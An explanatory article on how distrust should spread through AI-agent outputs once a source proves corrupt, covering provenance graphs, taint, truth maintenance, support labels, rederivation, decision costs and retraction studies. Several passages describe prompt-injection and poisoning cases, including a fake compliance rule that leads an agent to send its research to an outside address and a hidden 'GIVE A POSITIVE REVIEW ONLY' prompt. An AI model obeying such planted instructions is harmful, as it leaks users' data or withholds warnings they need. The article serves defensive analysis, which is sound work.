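# How distrust should spread through AI-generated outputs when a source proves corrupt

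## The problem and its terms

AI systems read documents, summarize them, store notes and act on them. When a document turns out to be false or malicious, its content may already have passed into summaries, decisions and new data. Someone then has to decide which of these to withdraw, recheck or leave alone. Work on that decision is scattered across software security, the study of retracted papers and recent experiments on AI agents.

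Suppose a city wants to know whether to buy a certain battery for its buses, and asks a research agent. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as web search and often keeping a memory between sessions. This one reads 20 documents and writes a note on each. It merges notes 1 to 7 into summary A, notes 8 to 14 into summary B and notes 15 to 20 into summary C, then writes one report from the three summaries. A week later, a city employee discovers that document 7 is a fabricated report of a battery test that no laboratory ran.

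Document 7 is the corrupted source, an input that someone later finds to be poisoned (altered to mislead), injected (carrying hidden instructions) or simply wrong. A derived output is anything a system produces using a source, directly or through other outputs. The notes, summaries and report are all derived outputs, as an answer, an action, a dataset or a trained model would be.

An output's provenance is the record of the inputs and steps that produced it. A dependency graph shows provenance as a diagram, with an arrow from each input to anything made from it. The graph for the bus report has 20 arrows from documents to notes, 20 from notes to summaries and three from summaries to the report. The only path from document 7 runs through note 7 and summary A to the report, so three of the 24 derived outputs are downstream of the fabrication.

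That count assumes the agent could see only one document while it wrote each note. Many agents instead keep a running context, which *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models as all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning strung together. With a running context, the agent could still see document 7 when it wrote notes 8 to 20, so the graph needs 13 more arrows. That puts 18 of the 24 outputs downstream of document 7, and only notes 1 to 6 are clear.

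The example is small by current standards. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes research systems that keep sources, interim findings and past searches in a local store and write their reports from it. It also cites OpenAI's description of a product that draws on hundreds of online sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues took 100 research tasks and planted misleading documents, without hidden instructions, where the agents would search. With one such document present, the share of final reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average. The falsehoods were detectable, since Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search access all classed as misleading when asked to check them. Those five included the three models that ran the open-source agents.

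### Influence, support and truth

Suppose the bus report contains three claims. The first is that the battery lasts twelve years, which appears only in document 7. The second is that it charges in under an hour, which appears in both document 7 and document 3, the operating log of a bus company in another city. The third is that the city runs 400 buses, which comes from document 12, a municipal record. For each claim, we can ask whether document 7 influenced it, whether enough evidence for it remains without document 7, and whether it is true.

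| Claim in the report | Did document 7 influence it? | Enough evidence without document 7? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts twelve years | Yes | No | Unknown |
| It charges in under an hour | Probably; a rerun could show it | Yes, if document 3 is independent | Likely, if the log is accurate |
| The city runs 400 buses | Probably not | Yes, from document 12 | As reliable as the municipal record |

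*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, defines influence as causal. A source influenced an agent if the agent would have acted differently had the source been absent or different. Testing this usually means removing or altering the source and running the step again. A log can show that a particular document was in the agent's context, but that alone doesn't show that the step depended on it, because a step may take in ten documents and depend on only one.

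Support is a relation between two pieces of content, and an outsider can judge it by reading both. A passage supports a claim whether or not an agent retrieved it. Content can also influence an agent without supporting its claims, so treating influence as support leads to misjudgments. The survey describes two such cases. In one, a tool's output changes an agent's decision but doesn't justify the claim the agent ends up making. In the other, a false memory triggers an action but supports nothing.

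The city needs independent support for the charging claim, meaning evidence that does not rest on the corrupted source. Document 3 provides it if the bus company timed its own charging. If the company copied the figure from the fabricated test, the two documents amount to one source. A support label records such facts by listing alternative sets of evidence for an output, each claimed to be enough on its own. The charging claim has the label {document 3} or {document 7}, so it survives the loss of document 7. The battery-life claim has only {document 7}, so it falls. The claim that twelve-year batteries would save money across 400 buses needs {document 7, document 12} together, so it also falls, even though document 12 is sound. Theorists have worked out how to compute such labels through long chains of inference.

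False independence has occurred in practice. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. Other researchers then cited the invention in a peer-reviewed journal. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that this citation made the condition rank even higher with the chatbots. That effect is her inference, but the citation alone is enough to mislead a person counting sources, who would find a preprint and a journal article that both rest on one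 fabrication.

Even when independent support for a claim exists, the agent may not have used it. *DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks, each with two chains of truthful records leading to the right answer. Adding one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points among four models that had done well without it; GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. The truthful records were still searchable. So someone has to compare the charging time in document 3 with the one in the report, rather than only check that document 3 contains a charging time.

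A cleanup can establish whether the city still has good reason to believe a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The bus company's log may contain an honest error, and the battery may really last twelve years, since a fabricated figure can happen to be correct. Somebody would have to test a battery to find out how long it lasts.

### Poisoned, injected and mistaken inputs

The kind of corruption affects where to look for damage. A mistaken source is the mildest case. If a real laboratory had run the test and misplaced a decimal point, it could issue a correction, the rest of document 7 would still be usable as evidence, and the city could trace the wrong figure through the graph and replace it. Sometimes the original document is fine and the fault arises further down. The faulty agent memories described in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) include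 outdated memories, memories that belong to the wrong user, and summaries that have drifted from what they summarize. Repair then starts at the bad note, and document 7 can stay.

Poisoning calls for more suspicion because it is meant to mislead. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on training data, but researchers who study agents also use "poisoning" for documents and memories planted after training. An attacker may include accurate material in a poisoned document to make the false parts more believable. The same attacker may also have planted other documents, so Document 3 should be re-examined before it counts as independent.

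An injected source corrupts outputs by giving the model instructions. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains, so an attacker can place an instruction in a web page or file that the model will read as data. Suppose document 7 contains a line in white type instructing the agent to leave out any mention of battery fires. Document 11 describes such a fire, and the agent omits it from note 11. Summary B and the report then lack a warning that the city needed. A search of note 11 for figures or phrases from document 7 finds nothing. The simple graph, which has one document per note, also has no path from document 7 to note 11.

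Cai and colleagues call this implicit control influence, as opposed to explicit propagation, in which the source's content survives in some form. In one of their test scenarios, a poisoned search result contains a supposed compliance rule that requires the agent to submit all results to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent switches tools and sends its research there. Only the address in the outgoing message comes from the poisoned page; the rest is the agent's own findings. Repairing the agent's files would not recall the message.

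Finding a hidden instruction does not prove that it worked. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists seven manuscripts containing an identical hidden order to AI reviewers, ending "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW ONLY." A simple test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) did not show that such a prompt had any effect, because the model already rated the paper very highly without the hidden text and ignored a request to keep quiet about weaknesses. An injection in document 7 would be a reason to recheck everything the agent wrote while that document was in its context, including notes on unrelated subjects, though some of those notes will be sound.

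### Responses and the two errors

For each derived output the city has six possible responses, and it can combine them:

- Keep the output in use as it stands. This suits the note on the size of the bus fleet.
- Flag it, leaving it in use with a visible warning. The report might carry one for the day or two that a review takes.
- Quarantine it: take it out of use but hold on to it for inspection, as with summary A while someone works out what it owes to document 7.
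- Recheck it against the evidence that remains, for instance by comparing the charging claim with document 3.
- Re-derive it. Re-derivation means producing an output again without the corrupted source, to see whether it still comes out. The agent would write summary A afresh from notes 1 to 6.
- Delete it, which is the natural end for note 7 once nobody needs it as a record of what happened.

Deleting only document 7 would leave "twelve years" in note 7, summary A and the report. If the city also deleted everything derived from the document, it would lose what the six sound notes contributed to summary A, as well as the whole report. The repair method of Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore deletes the faulty memories, quarantines derived memories that it finds are unsupported and still carry a faulty fact, and reruns only the affected steps that the final answer requires.

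To apply any of this at scale, a system needs to mark which outputs are under suspicion. Taint is a label for data from an untrusted source, and it passes to whatever a program makes from that data. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, give the typical rule for an operation on two values. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ record whether each input is tainted, the result's taint is *t*₁ ∨ *t*₂, so one tainted input is enough. By the same rule, summary A is tainted because one of its seven notes is.

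Taint tracking can fail in two ways. Overtainting means marking outputs as suspect when the corrupted source did not affect them. Undertainting means failing to mark outputs that it did affect. Schwartz and colleagues define both errors by whether a value derives from the source, but with language models it is safer to ask whether the source had any effect on the output, because of cases like the missing fire. In the bus report, the graph with arrows from document 7 to every later note overtaints, because it marks the fleet-size note, which the fabrication did not affect. The graph with one document per note undertaints, because it misses note 11. Researchers have measured how often ordinary software trackers make each error.

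Even if every taint label were correct, someone would still have to decide what to do with the tainted outputs. Suppose document 7 did influence the charging claim. The claim is correctly labeled as tainted, but document 3 also supports it, so withdrawing it would discard a good output. If a note is wrongly labeled as tainted and the response is to recheck it, the mistake takes only some extra reading time. A labeling error leaves a bad output in use or discards a good one only through the response to the label, and the right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

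### Why language models are harder to trace than copies

In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. If a program doubles a number that a user typed in and then adds five, each operation is explicit, so the tracker can copy the number's label to the result. The tracker can't do this with a language model, because no such explicit steps connect the words the model reads to the words it writes.

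Paraphrase removes the wording that a tracker could match. "Twelve years" in document 7 may become "a long service life" in summary A. In another scenario from Cai and colleagues, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden request for confidential patient details, rewrites those details in an analyst's language and puts them into a memo, so no exact string survives. A tracker could flag every report that follows a web search, but that would also flag harmless research.

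Merging makes it hard to assign a sentence to a source. One line of summary A may draw on four notes, and removing any one of them might leave the line nearly unchanged. Once merged into a report, a false sub-conclusion can also gain credibility from the correct citations around it, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) observes, and a reader is unlikely to check any particular citation among dozens. Condensing notes into long-term memory can remove even more evidence of where a claim came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the malicious wording and the identity of the source both disappear while the trigger for a later action remains.

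A model can also repeat claims it learned in training. Suppose that the agent rewrites summary A without document 7 and "twelve years" appears again. Another document may contain the figure. The model may also have learned it in training, possibly from web pages that repeat the same fabricated test, in which case the rerun removed the document but not its influence. Osmanovic Thunström placed the bixonimania texts where Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use as training data, was likely to collect them. Asking the agent where it got the figure gives only weak evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

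## Theory: which conclusions fall with a source, and when to withhold them

Once the city knows that document 7 is fabricated, it has to work out which claims in the report have lost their evidence. The same problem arises when someone withdraws an input from a program that reasons by fixed rules. Computer scientists have exact methods for this, some of them more than forty years old. The methods also show what an AI agent would have to record for the city to apply them to the report.

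### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each belief, so that a program can tell which beliefs to give up when a reason fails. Jon Doyle published an influential design in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the work is split between two components. A problem solver draws inferences and reports each one as a justification, which names the conclusion and the statements that support it. The truth maintenance system stores these justifications and determines which statements to believe. It treats a statement such as "the battery lasts twelve years" as a symbol, without interpreting it, and computes only which symbols follow from which.

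In Doyle's design, every belief is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification lists the beliefs that must be in and can also list beliefs that must be out, so a conclusion can hold unless there is evidence against it. Suppose the agent shortlists every battery that has no reported recall, and document 7 reports that a rival battery was recalled, so the rival drops off the shortlist. When the city withdraws document 7, the rival should return, but a cleanup that only looks for things to delete would leave it off.

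Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objected that this makes "what if" questions awkward, because there is no efficient way to change an assumption temporarily and then return to the earlier state. His own system stores each belief with the sets of starting assumptions under which it holds. For the bus report, the starting assumptions would be "document 1 is reliable", "document 2 is reliable" and so on. The city could then see, without redoing the reasoning, which conclusions would fall if it stopped trusting a given document or group of documents.

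These sets form the support label defined earlier. De Kleer requires a label to have four properties. It is sound if each listed set is enough for the conclusion, and complete if every sufficient set of documents contains one of the listed sets. It is minimal if no listed set contains another, and consistent if no listed set leads to a contradiction. For example, if documents 3 and 7 gave incompatible charging times, the system would drop any set that includes both and keep the claims that need only one of them.

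Soundness and completeness matter most for a cleanup. An unsound label lists evidence that is not enough to support an output, so the city may keep using a bad one. The city may also discard a good output if its label is incomplete, meaning that it omits evidence that would have been enough.

### The support-label rule

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, states the rule for withdrawals compactly. Let D be the set of withdrawn sources and let output *a* have the label

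L(a) = {S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ}.

Then *a* survives exactly when at least one Sᵢ shares nothing with D.

A program can build labels starting from the documents. A statement taken straight from document 12 gets a label with one set, {12}. When a conclusion needs several statements together, the program merges one set from each statement's label, in every possible combination. If there are several ways to reach the conclusion, it pools the resulting sets. Finally, it removes any set that contains another.

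Suppose the report also claims that the city's existing chargers could serve the whole fleet overnight. That claim depends on the charging time (from document 3 or document 7), the number of buses (from document 12) and the number of chargers (from document 18). Merging gives two sets, {3, 12, 18} and {7, 12, 18}.

| Claim in the report | Support label | Document 7 withdrawn | Documents 3 and 7 withdrawn |
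|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts twelve years | {7} | Falls | Falls |
| It charges in under an hour | {3} or {7} | Survives | Falls |
| The city runs 400 buses | {12} | Survives | Survives |
| Existing chargers could serve the fleet overnight | {3, 12, 18} or {7, 12, 18} | Survives | Falls |
| Twelve-year batteries would save money across 400 buses | {7, 12} | Falls | Falls |

The city needs the last column if it learns that the bus company behind document 3 copied its charging time from the fabricated test.

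Each label in the table belongs to a single claim. If summary A had one label for its whole text, each set in that label would have to support every sentence. If any sentence rested only on document 7, distrusting that document would then mean distrusting the whole summary.

Labels can also grow fast. A conclusion that needs ten facts, each available from either of two documents, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternative sets. Choudhary stores only the smallest sets, at most eight per output. Dropping a valid set can only make an output look less well supported than it is, so this limit can lead to discarding good outputs but not to keeping bad ones.

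### Notes that support only each other

The rule works only if the sets in a label consist of original sources. Suppose note 7 records, from document 7, that the battery has a cold-weather certificate. The agent repeats this in note 15, on winter service, and cites note 7. In a later session it revises note 7 and adds note 15 as confirmation. The city then withdraws document 7. Both claims still have a recorded reason, because the notes cite each other. A cleanup that checks only whether each claim has a remaining reason would keep both indefinitely.

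Tracing the labels back to documents removes the problem, provided the computation starts in the right place. The two notes give two equations:

L(note 7) = {{7}} ∪ L(note 15)

L(note 15) = L(note 7)

These equations have more than one solution. They would hold if both notes had the label {7} or {12}, although neither note depends on document 12. The program therefore has to start with empty labels and add only what the documents require. In the first round, note 7 gets {7}. In the second, note 15 gets {7} from note 7. A third round changes nothing. Both notes rest on document 7 alone, so both fall if it proves corrupt.

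Doyle's system guarded against this by requiring well-founded support, meaning a chain of reasons that does not loop back on itself. It rejected a circular chain even if every link looked satisfied. De Kleer lists the search for such support among the drawbacks of Doyle's method, because the search has to cover the whole network of beliefs.

Simple counting has no such guard. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes an algorithm that stores only the number of ways to derive each conclusion. When inputs disappear, the counts fall, and the algorithm deletes any conclusion whose count reaches zero. Where no conclusion feeds back into its own derivation, this removes exactly what it should, with almost no overhead. It fails with the two notes because the count for note 7 drops only from two to one and the count for note 15 stays at one, so neither is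 deleted. The paper presents this algorithm only for cases without loops and offers a different one for the rest.

### Delete and rederive

That other algorithm is delete-and-rederive, often shortened to DRed. It needs no labels and no counts. It deletes too much on purpose and then restores what still follows. Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2015), in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation*, set out the steps, which in simplified form are:

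1. Remove the source, then follow the dependencies forward and mark every conclusion that has some derivation using it, directly or indirectly.
2. Delete everything marked.
3. For each deleted conclusion, test whether any rule still produces it from what is left, and restore it if so.
4. Use the restored conclusions to restore others, until nothing changes.

For the bus report, step 1 marks every claim in the table except the size of the fleet, including the cold-weather claim in both notes. After the deletion, the charging time returns because document 3 still gives it. The overnight claim then returns because the charging time is back and documents 12 and 18 were never removed. The cold-weather certificate stays out because both notes are gone, so neither can support the other.

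The algorithm can waste work. In a small example from Motik and colleagues, two facts, A and B, each imply C₁, which implies C₂, and so on up to Cₙ. Removing A makes the algorithm delete the entire chain and then rebuild it from B. Their alternative checks for other support before deleting anything, so it finds that C₁ still follows from B and stops there.

In one test by Motik and colleagues, on synthetic data about universities, a database held 2.2 billion facts, most of them inferred. They withdrew 100 of the original facts, and the correct update removed 160 facts in total. Delete-and-rederive marked 1.8 billion for deletion and took almost two and a half hours, while rebuilding everything from scratch took 58 minutes. Looking for other support first took 5.4 seconds, but its speed advantage depends on the data. When they withdrew five million facts from a simpler university dataset,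 it took 62 seconds and delete-and-rederive took 55.

Someone cleaning up after an AI agent faces the same choice, with model calls or staff time in place of database operations. If most affected outputs have other evidence, as when a popular claim appears in many documents, looking for that evidence first saves a lot of work, but the outputs stay in use during the search. Withdrawing all the affected outputs first is safer, but people have to do without many good outputs during the cleanup.

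### One formula for several questions

A flat list of the sources behind an output is not enough to decide whether it survives. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, show this with a database query whose results include two rows that both draw on inputs *r* and *s*. The lists are identical, but the derivations are not. Green and colleagues write them as polynomials, with multiplication for inputs used together and addition for alternative derivations:

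first row: 2r² + rs

second row: 2s² + rs

The term 2r² stands for two derivations that each use *r* twice, and *rs* stands for one that uses both inputs. Withdrawing *r* removes every term for the first row, so that row falls, but the second row survives because it still has 2s². An agent log that records only "documents used" would list the same two documents for both rows, so anyone relying on it would have to keep both or discard both.

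In this notation, where x₃ stands for document 3 and so on, the charging claim is x₃ + x₇ and the overnight claim is (x₃ + x₇)·x₁₂·x₁₈. The notation is useful because the variables can take many kinds of value. The values must have an addition and a multiplication that follow the familiar laws of arithmetic, but they don't need subtraction. Mathematicians call such a system a commutative semiring.

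With "true" and "false" as values, addition becomes "or", multiplication becomes "and", and the formula gives the support-label rule. Setting x₇ to false and the rest to true leaves the overnight claim true. With whole numbers, setting every variable to 1 counts a claim's derivations. The overnight claim has two, and one remains when x₇ is 0. With scores between 0 and 1, addition can mean taking the larger value and multiplication the smaller. A claim then gets the score of the lowest-scoring document in its best derivation. Green and colleagues wanted the method for ORCHESTRA, a project in which separate databases share data. Each participant could set its own conditions for trusting data, and deletions had to be passed from one database to the next.

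### The deletion problem that is hard

Choudhary remarks that even with correct justifications, "minimal deletion is NP-hard", which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The result comes from Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002), in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, and concerns choosing which inputs to delete so that an unwanted output disappears. Tracing the effects of a bad source goes in the opposite direction, from an input to its outputs, so the result does not show that tracing is intractable.

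Buneman and colleagues give an example with two tables. One lists which users belong to which groups, and the other lists which files each group may open. A query combines them into a list of users and the files they can open. Suppose an administrator wants to stop Ana from opening the payroll file, which three of her groups may open. For each group, the administrator must remove either Ana or the file. That gives 2³ = 8 minimal combinations of removals, and each may also take other files away from Ana or take payroll away from other people. Buneman and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination removes only the unwanted entry from the combined list.

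Finding the fewest input deletions that remove the entry, regardless of what else they remove, is also NP-hard in general. Both problems are hard for queries that match rows across tables and then drop columns, as this one does, and for queries that match rows and pool several results. Both are easy for queries that only filter and match rows, and for queries that filter rows, drop columns and pool results without matching across tables. Buneman and colleagues add that the side-effect problem becomes easy when the tables are matched on unique keys, as most are in practice.

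The forward question is easier. If Ana leaves one group, a program checks whether another of her groups can open each of her files. Listing every alternative set for an output may take exponential space, as in the example with 1,024 sets, but a program can decide what survives one particular withdrawal without that list. It starts from the remaining documents and applies the rules until nothing new appears.

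The city knows that document 7 is bad, so it has the forward problem. It would face the backward problem, which is the hard one, if it knew only that the savings claim was wrong and wanted to disown as few documents as possible to remove that claim. Database researchers call the backward problem "deletion propagation", as in *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2021), although the phrase sounds like the forward one.

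### Degrees of doubt

The methods so far treat a document as either reliable or withdrawn. In practice the city also has doubts about the documents it keeps. Let qᵢ be the probability that the evidence set Sᵢ is sound, meaning that everything in it is accurate. If the sets are sound or unsound independently of each other, all of them fail with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₘ), so

P(at least one set is sound) = 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ).

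Suppose that before the discovery the city gave the bus company's log, document 3, a 0.8 probability of being sound and the battery test, document 7, a probability of 0.6. The probability that the charging claim had sound support was then 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. Without document 7, it falls to 0.8. The claim survives under the label rule, but the chance that it has no sound support has risen from 8% to 20%.

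The formula gives the wrong probability when evidence sets overlap. The overnight claim has the sets {3, 12, 18} and {7, 12, 18}. If documents 12 and 18 each have a probability of 0.9, the sets were sound with probabilities 0.648 and 0.486 before the discovery, and the formula gives 0.82. This is too high because an error in document 12 would ruin both sets. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.75, where 0.92 is the probability that at least one of documents 3 and 7 is accurate. Green and colleagues describe a remedy from research on probabilistic databases, the event table. It keeps the events themselves ("document 12 is accurate") in the calculation and converts them to a probability only at the end, so a shared document counts once.

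An event table accounts only for overlaps that someone has recorded. If the bus company copied its charging time from the fabricated test, the 0.92 was never justified, and after the discovery the probability of sound support is zero, not 0.8. If the city doesn't know whether the company copied but puts the chance at 30%, the probability of sound support is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The error from treating copies as independent grows with the number of copies. If five websites are independent and each is right with probability 0.5, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. If all five repeat one press release, that probability is still 0.5. Adding copies cannot make the support more probable than the common source.

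The discovery can also change the probabilities of the remaining documents. Whoever planted document 7 may have planted others, so the 0.8 for document 3 should come down until somebody contacts the bus company. The agent can also be a hidden common source, because it read all 20 documents. If it tends to misread charging times, notes 3 and 7 may share an error that neither document contains.

### When to keep, discard or check

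These probabilities do not settle what to do, because the harm from a bad output varies. Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, *L* the harm from using a bad one, *V* the value lost by discarding a good one, and *c* the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

- keep: pL, because harm occurs only if the output is bad
- discard: (1 − p)V, because discarding loses something only if the output was good
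- check: c, after which the bad outputs go and the good ones stay

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost. Without a check, keeping is better than discarding when *p*L < (1 − *p*)V, or equivalently when *p* < V/(L + V). At that threshold, both options have an expected cost of LV/(L + V), which is the most a perfect check can save. A check that costs more than this is not worth running at any value of *p*.

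For the first case, suppose nothing important depends on the agent's note on charging time. A claim can be true even if none of its recorded support is sound, so *p* is at most the 20% calculated earlier. A wrong figure would waste $50 of someone's time, a good note is worth $20, and checking takes $15 of staff time. For the second case, suppose a hospital's research agent has recommended a drug dose, and one of the papers behind it has turned out to be false. The paper was probably peripheral, so *p* is only 2%. The hospital puts the harm from a wrong dose at $500,000, the value of a good recommendation at $5,000 and the cost of a pharmacist's review at $300.

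| Output | Chance it is bad | Keep | Discard | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on charging time | 20% | **$10** | $16 | $15 |
| Dose recommendation | 2% | $10,000 | $4,900 | **$300** |

The note is ten times as likely to be bad as the recommendation, but the city should still leave it in use. The hospital should have a pharmacist review the recommendation. If no pharmacist is available, it should discard the recommendation rather than keep it, because the probability that the recommendation is bad exceeds the threshold V/(L + V), which is just under 1%.

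The harm *L* has to include harm to everything built on the output. If the city's purchase depends on the note, a wrong charging time might cost $5,000 instead of $50. Keeping the note then costs $1,000 on average, and the $15 check becomes the best option, narrowly ahead of discarding. Finding out what relies on a note requires the dependency graph.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check catches a bad output with probability *s* and wrongly rejects a good one with probability *f*. Its expected cost becomes

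c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fV.

The middle term is the harm from bad outputs that pass, and the last is the value of good outputs that the check rejects. If the pharmacist catches 90% of wrong doses and rejects 5% of right ones, the review costs $300 + $1,000 + $245 = $1,545, far below the alternatives. If the pharmacist catches only half of the wrong doses, the review costs $5,545, and discarding the recommendation is better at $4,900. A pass from this weaker review would lower the chance of a wrong dose from 2% to about 1.1%, which is still above the threshold for keeping the recommendation, so the hospital would discard it either way and the money spent on the review would be wasted.

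A second model that reads the same documents may be a weak check on the first. It may catch misreadings, but it will probably miss an error that several of the documents share.

Checks also take time, so someone has to decide whether the output stays in use meanwhile. The same comparison applies, with *L* and *V* now standing for the harm and the value of using the output during the check. Quarantine is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)V. The hospital would quarantine the dose recommendation during the review, while the city could leave the low-stakes note in place with a flag.

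### Complete records and repeatable steps

De Kleer states that a truth maintenance system works out what follows from the justifications it has received, not from the problem solver's own logic. This hardly matters in a database, where a stated rule produces every derived row and the record can therefore be complete. A language model has no such rules to record. In the earlier case of the omitted battery fire, note 11 would still pass as sound even if each of its sentences had an accurate support label. A log of everything in the agent's context would catch that case but would also cause overtainting. Someone could ask the model to write the labels, but those would be claims about its own reasoning and would need testing.

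Rederivation also depends on a step giving the same result each time. A database query does, but a language model usually samples its words with some randomness. Choudhary used a Claude model to build a knowledge graph (a network of extracted facts, links and summaries) from 300 medical abstracts, then rebuilt it from the same abstracts. The two graphs differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. A third build, which left out 61 retracted papers, differed from the first in only 6,248 items, probably because it could reuse stored model answers wherever the input had not changed. If the city reruns the agent without document 7, it therefore can't attribute every difference between the two reports to the fabrication.

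The city can repeat a single step several times and count how often the claim comes back. Choudhary does this five times for each affected output. An output counts as one the model would still produce if at least four attempts reproduce it, as one it would not produce if at most one does, and as undecided if two or three do. Delete-and-rederive has no undecided category, because a fixed rule either produces a conclusion or does not. The city has only an estimate of *p* for an undecided output, so whether to withhold it depends on the harm it could do and the cost of having a person review it.

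## Studies of retracted papers: who keeps citing them and what changes without them

When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly withdraws work that other researchers may already have used. Reference lists record many of those uses, so researchers can draw on decades of retractions to study how people treat work built on a source that has failed. People have both kept using bad findings and turned away from sound ones.

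A retracted paper is not always a corrupted source, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing ethics approval, and the results may still be valid. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% to 54% of retractions stem from problems with methods or data, depending on the study.

### Who keeps citing retracted papers

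In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million freely available articles for passages citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 such passages in articles that appeared after the year of the retraction. They excluded the retraction year because an author might have submitted an article before the notice came out. To find acknowledgments of the retraction, they looked in and around each passage for words such as "retract" and "withdraw", checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice, and read the candidates. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

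Cor and Sood (2022), in *Propagation of Error*, found much the same across all fields of science. Of the 256 articles they read that cited a retracted paper at least a year after its retraction, 234 (91%) mentioned no problem with it. Of 87 articles that cited such papers earlier, 85 (98%) mentioned none. Publishing the retraction therefore changed what authors wrote in only a small share of cases.

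One of Cor and Sood's examples is a 2005 paper reporting that human stem cells can turn cancerous on their own in the laboratory. The authors retracted it in 2010, when they could not reproduce the result and the evidence pointed to contaminated cell cultures. The paper had more than 375 citations by then and gained over 400 more by January 2022. In 2012 another team cited the supposed cancer risk as an obstacle to a treatment that had worked in their own experiments. So a bad source left in use can count against good work as well as support bad work.

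Several findings suggest that many authors who cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction are unaware of it, though their silence doesn't prove this. Hsiao and Schneider found that citations to retracted papers appear in much the same parts of an article before and after the retraction, so authors seem to keep using the papers for the same purposes. Famous cases are different. After The Lancet fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 72% of citations noted the retraction. Many authors may never see a retraction notice. In a check of 150 retracted papers that Hsiao and Schneider describe, PubMed labeled all 150 as retracted, while another database, CINAHL, labeled none. An author who saved a copy before the retraction won't see a label either.

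### What a citation count leaves out

A count of citations after retraction can badly overstate how much people still rely on a paper. *Self-correction in science* (2022) gives the example of a paper with 232 citations before its retraction and 1,192 after. The first figure covers the two years between publication and retraction, and the second covers about fifteen years, so citations fell from about 116 a year to about 80.

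Some citations made after a retraction are proper. Of the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction, 35 explained why the authors had excluded the paper and 62 used it as an example of bad science. A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, has to list what it left out and why. But a critical citation is not always a warning. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, describe a retracted paper on brain images whose one negative citation was only a claim that a newer method performed better.

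A fall in citations is just as hard to interpret, because nearly all papers are cited less as they age. Hsiao and Schneider compared retracted papers with unretracted ones that had the same publication year and number of citations. Between 2013 and 2020, the share still being cited fell from 80% to 25% among the retracted papers and from 60% to 26% among the others. Part of both declines comes from the method, which counted a paper as still being cited in a given year if anyone cited it that year or later. Because the data ended in August 2020, there was little time left for papers to qualify in the last few years.

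Researchers estimate the effect of retraction by comparing each retracted paper with similar unretracted papers. If citations to both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, any gap that opens after the retraction is its effect. In Cor and Sood's data, the median retracted paper fell from four citations a year to two around its retraction, while the median comparison paper stayed at three. Using their full model, they estimate a drop of nearly 50%.

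*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) is an early example of this design. Its sample was 677 biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog on academic publishing. The study found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline" in citations. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis on a larger set, and *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) extended it beyond biomedicine.

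| Study | Comparison papers | Fall in citations to the retracted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Neighbors in the same journal | Over 60% |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Neighbors in the same journal issue | 69% |
| Lu and colleagues | Same field and year, similar earlier citations | 82% to 86%, five or more years later |
| Cor and Sood | Same journal, period and field | Nearly 50% |

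These results are compatible with the 5.4%. Many authors stop citing a paper once a journal retracts it, but most of those who continue don't mention the retraction. Judging the effect of retraction therefore requires looking at both the drop in citations and the thousands of articles that still present the findings as sound.

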